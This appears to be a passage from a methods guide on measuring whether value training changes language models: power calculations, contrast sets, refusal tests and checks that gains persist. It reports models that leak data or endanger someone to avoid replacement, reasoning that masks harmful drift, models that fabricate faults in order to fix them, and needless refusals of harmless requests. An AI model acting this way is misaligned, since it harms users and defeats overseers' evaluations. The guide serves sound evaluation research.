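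A test of whether stated reasons change a model's values should control for length, because adding reasons also makes the training text longer. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification, a written description of how a model should behave. One version contained five rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. With the rules alone, one model misinterpreted them in its reasoning to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. This fell to 12% with the subrules and 2% with the reasons, so the extra length does not fully explain the effect of the reasons.

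### How many test cases and training runs

Suppose the final-only arm behaves badly in 15% of test cases and a better method would lower this to 10%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of cases. When each model answers each case once, it reduces to

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)}{\delta^2}.$$

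Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores on a case, 1 for bad behaviour and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. A score that equals 1 with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. If each arm gets its own cases, the covariance is zero and

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.1275+0.09}{0.05^2} \approx 683.$$

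The number changes a great deal with the design.

| Comparison | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| 15% against 10%, separate cases for each arm | 683 |
| The same, but both arms answer the same cases and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 | 347 |
| 15% against 10%, separate cases, corrected for five comparisons with the final-only arm | 1,017 |
| 1% against 0.5%, separate cases | 4,671 |

Giving every arm the same cases is therefore an easy way to reduce the number of cases needed. The last row shows how many are needed when the baseline almost never misbehaves on the test, as with the honeypots after training on difficult advice.

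The cases must also be independent, which paraphrases of the same dilemma are not. If the scores on any two paraphrases of a dilemma have a correlation of 0.5, then 684 prompts, six for each of 114 dilemmas, carry only as much information as 195 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions can make the standard error three times as large. Asking the same questions many times doesn't solve the problem either. Brazilek and Tidmarsh put each of their 26 questions to the model 30 times, which measures its behaviour on those questions precisely but provides little evidence about its behaviour on others.

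More test cases cannot make up for having only one training run per arm, because two runs on the same data can produce different models. Suppose the rate of bad behaviour varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per arm, the difference between arms has a standard error of at least $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\approx 2.8$ points, however many cases there are. A true gap of 5 points would reach significance only about 42% of the time. Five runs per arm, with about 1,370 cases per arm divided among them, would raise that to roughly 80%.

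Li and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with four training seeds. Jagadeesh and colleagues report error bars that cover variation between samples but not between training runs, a weakness in an otherwise careful design.

The experimenter should also test an unchanged model against itself. According to *evalci* (2026), a model that samples its answers at random can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran this check on 40 model configurations. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, as expected by chance. Kaplan also calculated that, for models that wrote no reasoning, the smallest change that 30 dilemmas with six paraphrases each could reliably detect was about 6.5 to 11 points. A smaller experiment that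 finds no difference between the arms may have missed one.

### First answers with revision switched off

The main measurement should be the model's first answer. Each model gets only the prompt, and the experimenter blocks any markers that start a critique or a reset. If the model normally reasons in writing before it answers, the experimenter should test it both with and without that reasoning.

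Kaplan's results show how much this setting can hide. He fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. He then asked the model about unrelated situations in which it could seek more resources or influence than its task needed. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often the model declined to do so, compared with one fine-tuned only on correct advice.

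| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A model whose training data was three-quarters harmful advice looked unaffected when reasoning was on. Training on revisions could mislead in the opposite direction, by teaching a model to correct its answers without changing its inclinations. When Kaplan replaced the harmful-advice model's reasoning with meaningless text, the text still hid roughly half as much of the change as the reasoning had, though he considers this estimate less certain. Because extra text can partly hide a change whatever it contains, the model trained only on final outputs should also get a second attempt of similar length when revision is on.

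### Situations far from training

The same approved answers can fit several values, so some test cases must be ones where those values lead to different actions. Li and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies identically on the preferences themselves. Questions about cheese could not have distinguished the copies afterwards, but the first preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

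Similarly, a model trained on the landlord record may have learned not to help deceive people, or only to take the landlord's side. A request from a landlord who wants help hiding mould from a prospective tenant would distinguish the two, which another request from a tenant would not. A test less like the training data might put the model in charge of a building's maintenance records, with instructions to get them through an audit, and let it discover that nobody carried out a required gas check. Li and colleagues' test differed from their training data to a similar degree. They fine-tuned models on single-turn conversations, then tested them as email agents that could leak data or endanger someone to avoid replacement. Adding the specification documents before fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful actions to 5% in one model and 7% in another, compared with 48% and 14% for a version of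 deliberative alignment without the documents.

Common sense is a poor guide to which values count as distant. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution. They tested each result on 66 values in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict. If a model follows a value in a share $a$ of scenarios before training and $a'$ afterwards, they score the change as

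$$G=\begin{cases}(a'-a)/(1-a) & \text{if } a'\ge a\\ (a'-a)/a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5 because it covers half the distance to 100%, and a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5 because it covers half the distance to zero. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The best measures of similarity in the model's internal activity reached 0.45. An experimenter could use such a measure to choose tests of values far from the trained one, and should include values that might get worse. For example, training on honesty towards landlords could make a model careless with a tenant's private information.

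Jagadeesh and colleagues offer a good example of testing across fields. One model, given trait training only on health conversations, beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and of cheating on impossible coding tasks. The model trained in all 12 fields beat the baseline on 44 of 53 outside tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Sixteen of these tests used real conversations with users, which are harder for a model to recognise as tests. The model beat the baseline on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, so artificial scenarios will probably overstate the improvement.

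### Contrast sets and needless refusals

The edited pairs that text classifiers trained on can also serve as tests. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) define a contrast set as a group of examples close to one original, usually with small changes that alter the correct answer. They measure a model's consistency, which is the share of sets in which it gets every example right. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the altered versions, and it got both right in 77.8% of pairs. On a reading test that required arithmetic, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. Gardner and colleagues also tested people on four of the datasets. People did almost as well on the altered examples as on the originals in three of them, and scored 6.8 points lower in the fourth.

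A contrast set for the landlord example could have a tenant with a cat ask for a message that postpones the inspection because of a damp treatment. The versions would differ in whether the treatment is real and whether the lease allows the cat. Where the lease forbids the cat, the tenant says that the aim is to hide it. The last three columns show whether a model that follows a crude rule would decide correctly.

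| Treatment | Cat | Write the message? | Refuses invented repairs | Refuses if the cat is forbidden | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Forbidden | No | Right | Right | Right |
| Invented | Allowed | No | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Real | Forbidden | No | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Real | Allowed | Yes | Right | Right | Wrong |

All three rules are 75% accurate and have a consistency of zero. Reviewers might disagree about the third row, since every word of the message would be true. The experimenter has to decide such cases before testing. Kaplan kept only questions whose acceptable answer he thought no reasonable reviewer would dispute.

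Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write contrast sets without consulting a model's answers, and found that most examples took one to three minutes to write. They also warn that these sets can expose a wrong rule but cannot prove that a model has the right one.

The fourth row tests for needless refusal, which a test made only of harmful requests cannot detect. *Lumen-bench* (2026) adds that such a test cannot show whether a model refused a task or failed at it. It pairs harmless requests with harmful ones, such as paying an authorised invoice and paying a bribe. Claude Haiku 4.5 took no harmful actions but completed only 61 of 110 harmless requests. *Safety for Whom?* puts alarming words in harmless settings, such as "shoot" in a competitive game.

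Jagadeesh and colleagues found that trait training raised refusals from 13.2% to 23.9% on their alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. To check whether refusals explained the gains, they compared only answers where neither model refused, and the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. This comparison is reassuring, but it excludes every case in which training changed whether the model refused, so both results belong in an experiment's report. Detecting a rise from 1.5% to 2.7% would take about 2,240 everyday conversations in each arm.

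### Whether the change survives later training

Developers usually keep training a model after training it for values, so researchers should give every arm the same later training and test it at several points during that training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh did this with ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals.

| Later training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
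|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

A lead of 36 points shrank to 6 and then to an insignificant half point. Researchers who stopped at the first row would have recommended a method whose advantage later disappeared. OpenAI likewise found that differences between its document-trained models tended to fade after reasoning training.

A harder test adds a little data that conflicts with the intended value. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter when they assign trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit pointed to the same ship. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that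 favoured profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so the test has to measure choices as well as stated reasons. In the landlord experiment, answers that help a user mislead someone could make up 2% of the later training data.

Jagadeesh and colleagues deliberately damaged models by fine-tuning them to give bad medical advice. Their trait-trained model's average score on three broader alignment tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.26 less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, any long period of it might have provided the same protection. A test of whether values persist needs the same matched arms as the first comparison.

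A model's ability to return to its values after violating them may also depend on which values a developer trains together. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values. Models whose values had more similar internal representations tended to be better at returning to them, with a correlation of 0.43.

### Signs that training taught the wrong thing

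A chain-trained model may learn to write a bad first draft so that it has something to correct. Its final answers could still look better than those of every other arm, but the experimenter can detect the problem by comparing its first drafts with revision switched on and off. If 25% of drafts are deceptive when the model can revise and 8% when it can't, the model is producing some of the faults it then removes.

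A model can also learn to criticise every draft, whether or not it has faults. If the model receives the approved letter to the landlord as a draft, it should leave the letter unchanged. A model that criticises approved letters as often as deceptive ones has learned only to produce a critique at that step. Another check is to replace the model's critique with one that identifies a different fault. If the revision stays the same, the model probably wasn't using the critique to revise.

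The hardest failure to notice is an improvement limited to cases that resemble the training edits. Training on an evaluation's own scenarios is the extreme form, but training on a narrow set of revisions can have the same effect. The experimenter should therefore leave one kind of fault, such as misleading by omission, out of the training data and score it separately. Suppose half the test cases invite invented facts and half invite misleading omissions. An overall fall in bad behaviour from 15% to 10% could mean that both kinds fell to 10%, or that invented facts fell to 5% while omissions stayed at 15%. In the second case, the improvement did not extend to the fault left out of training. To tell these outcomes apart reliably, each arm of the experiment needs about 680 cases of each kind.
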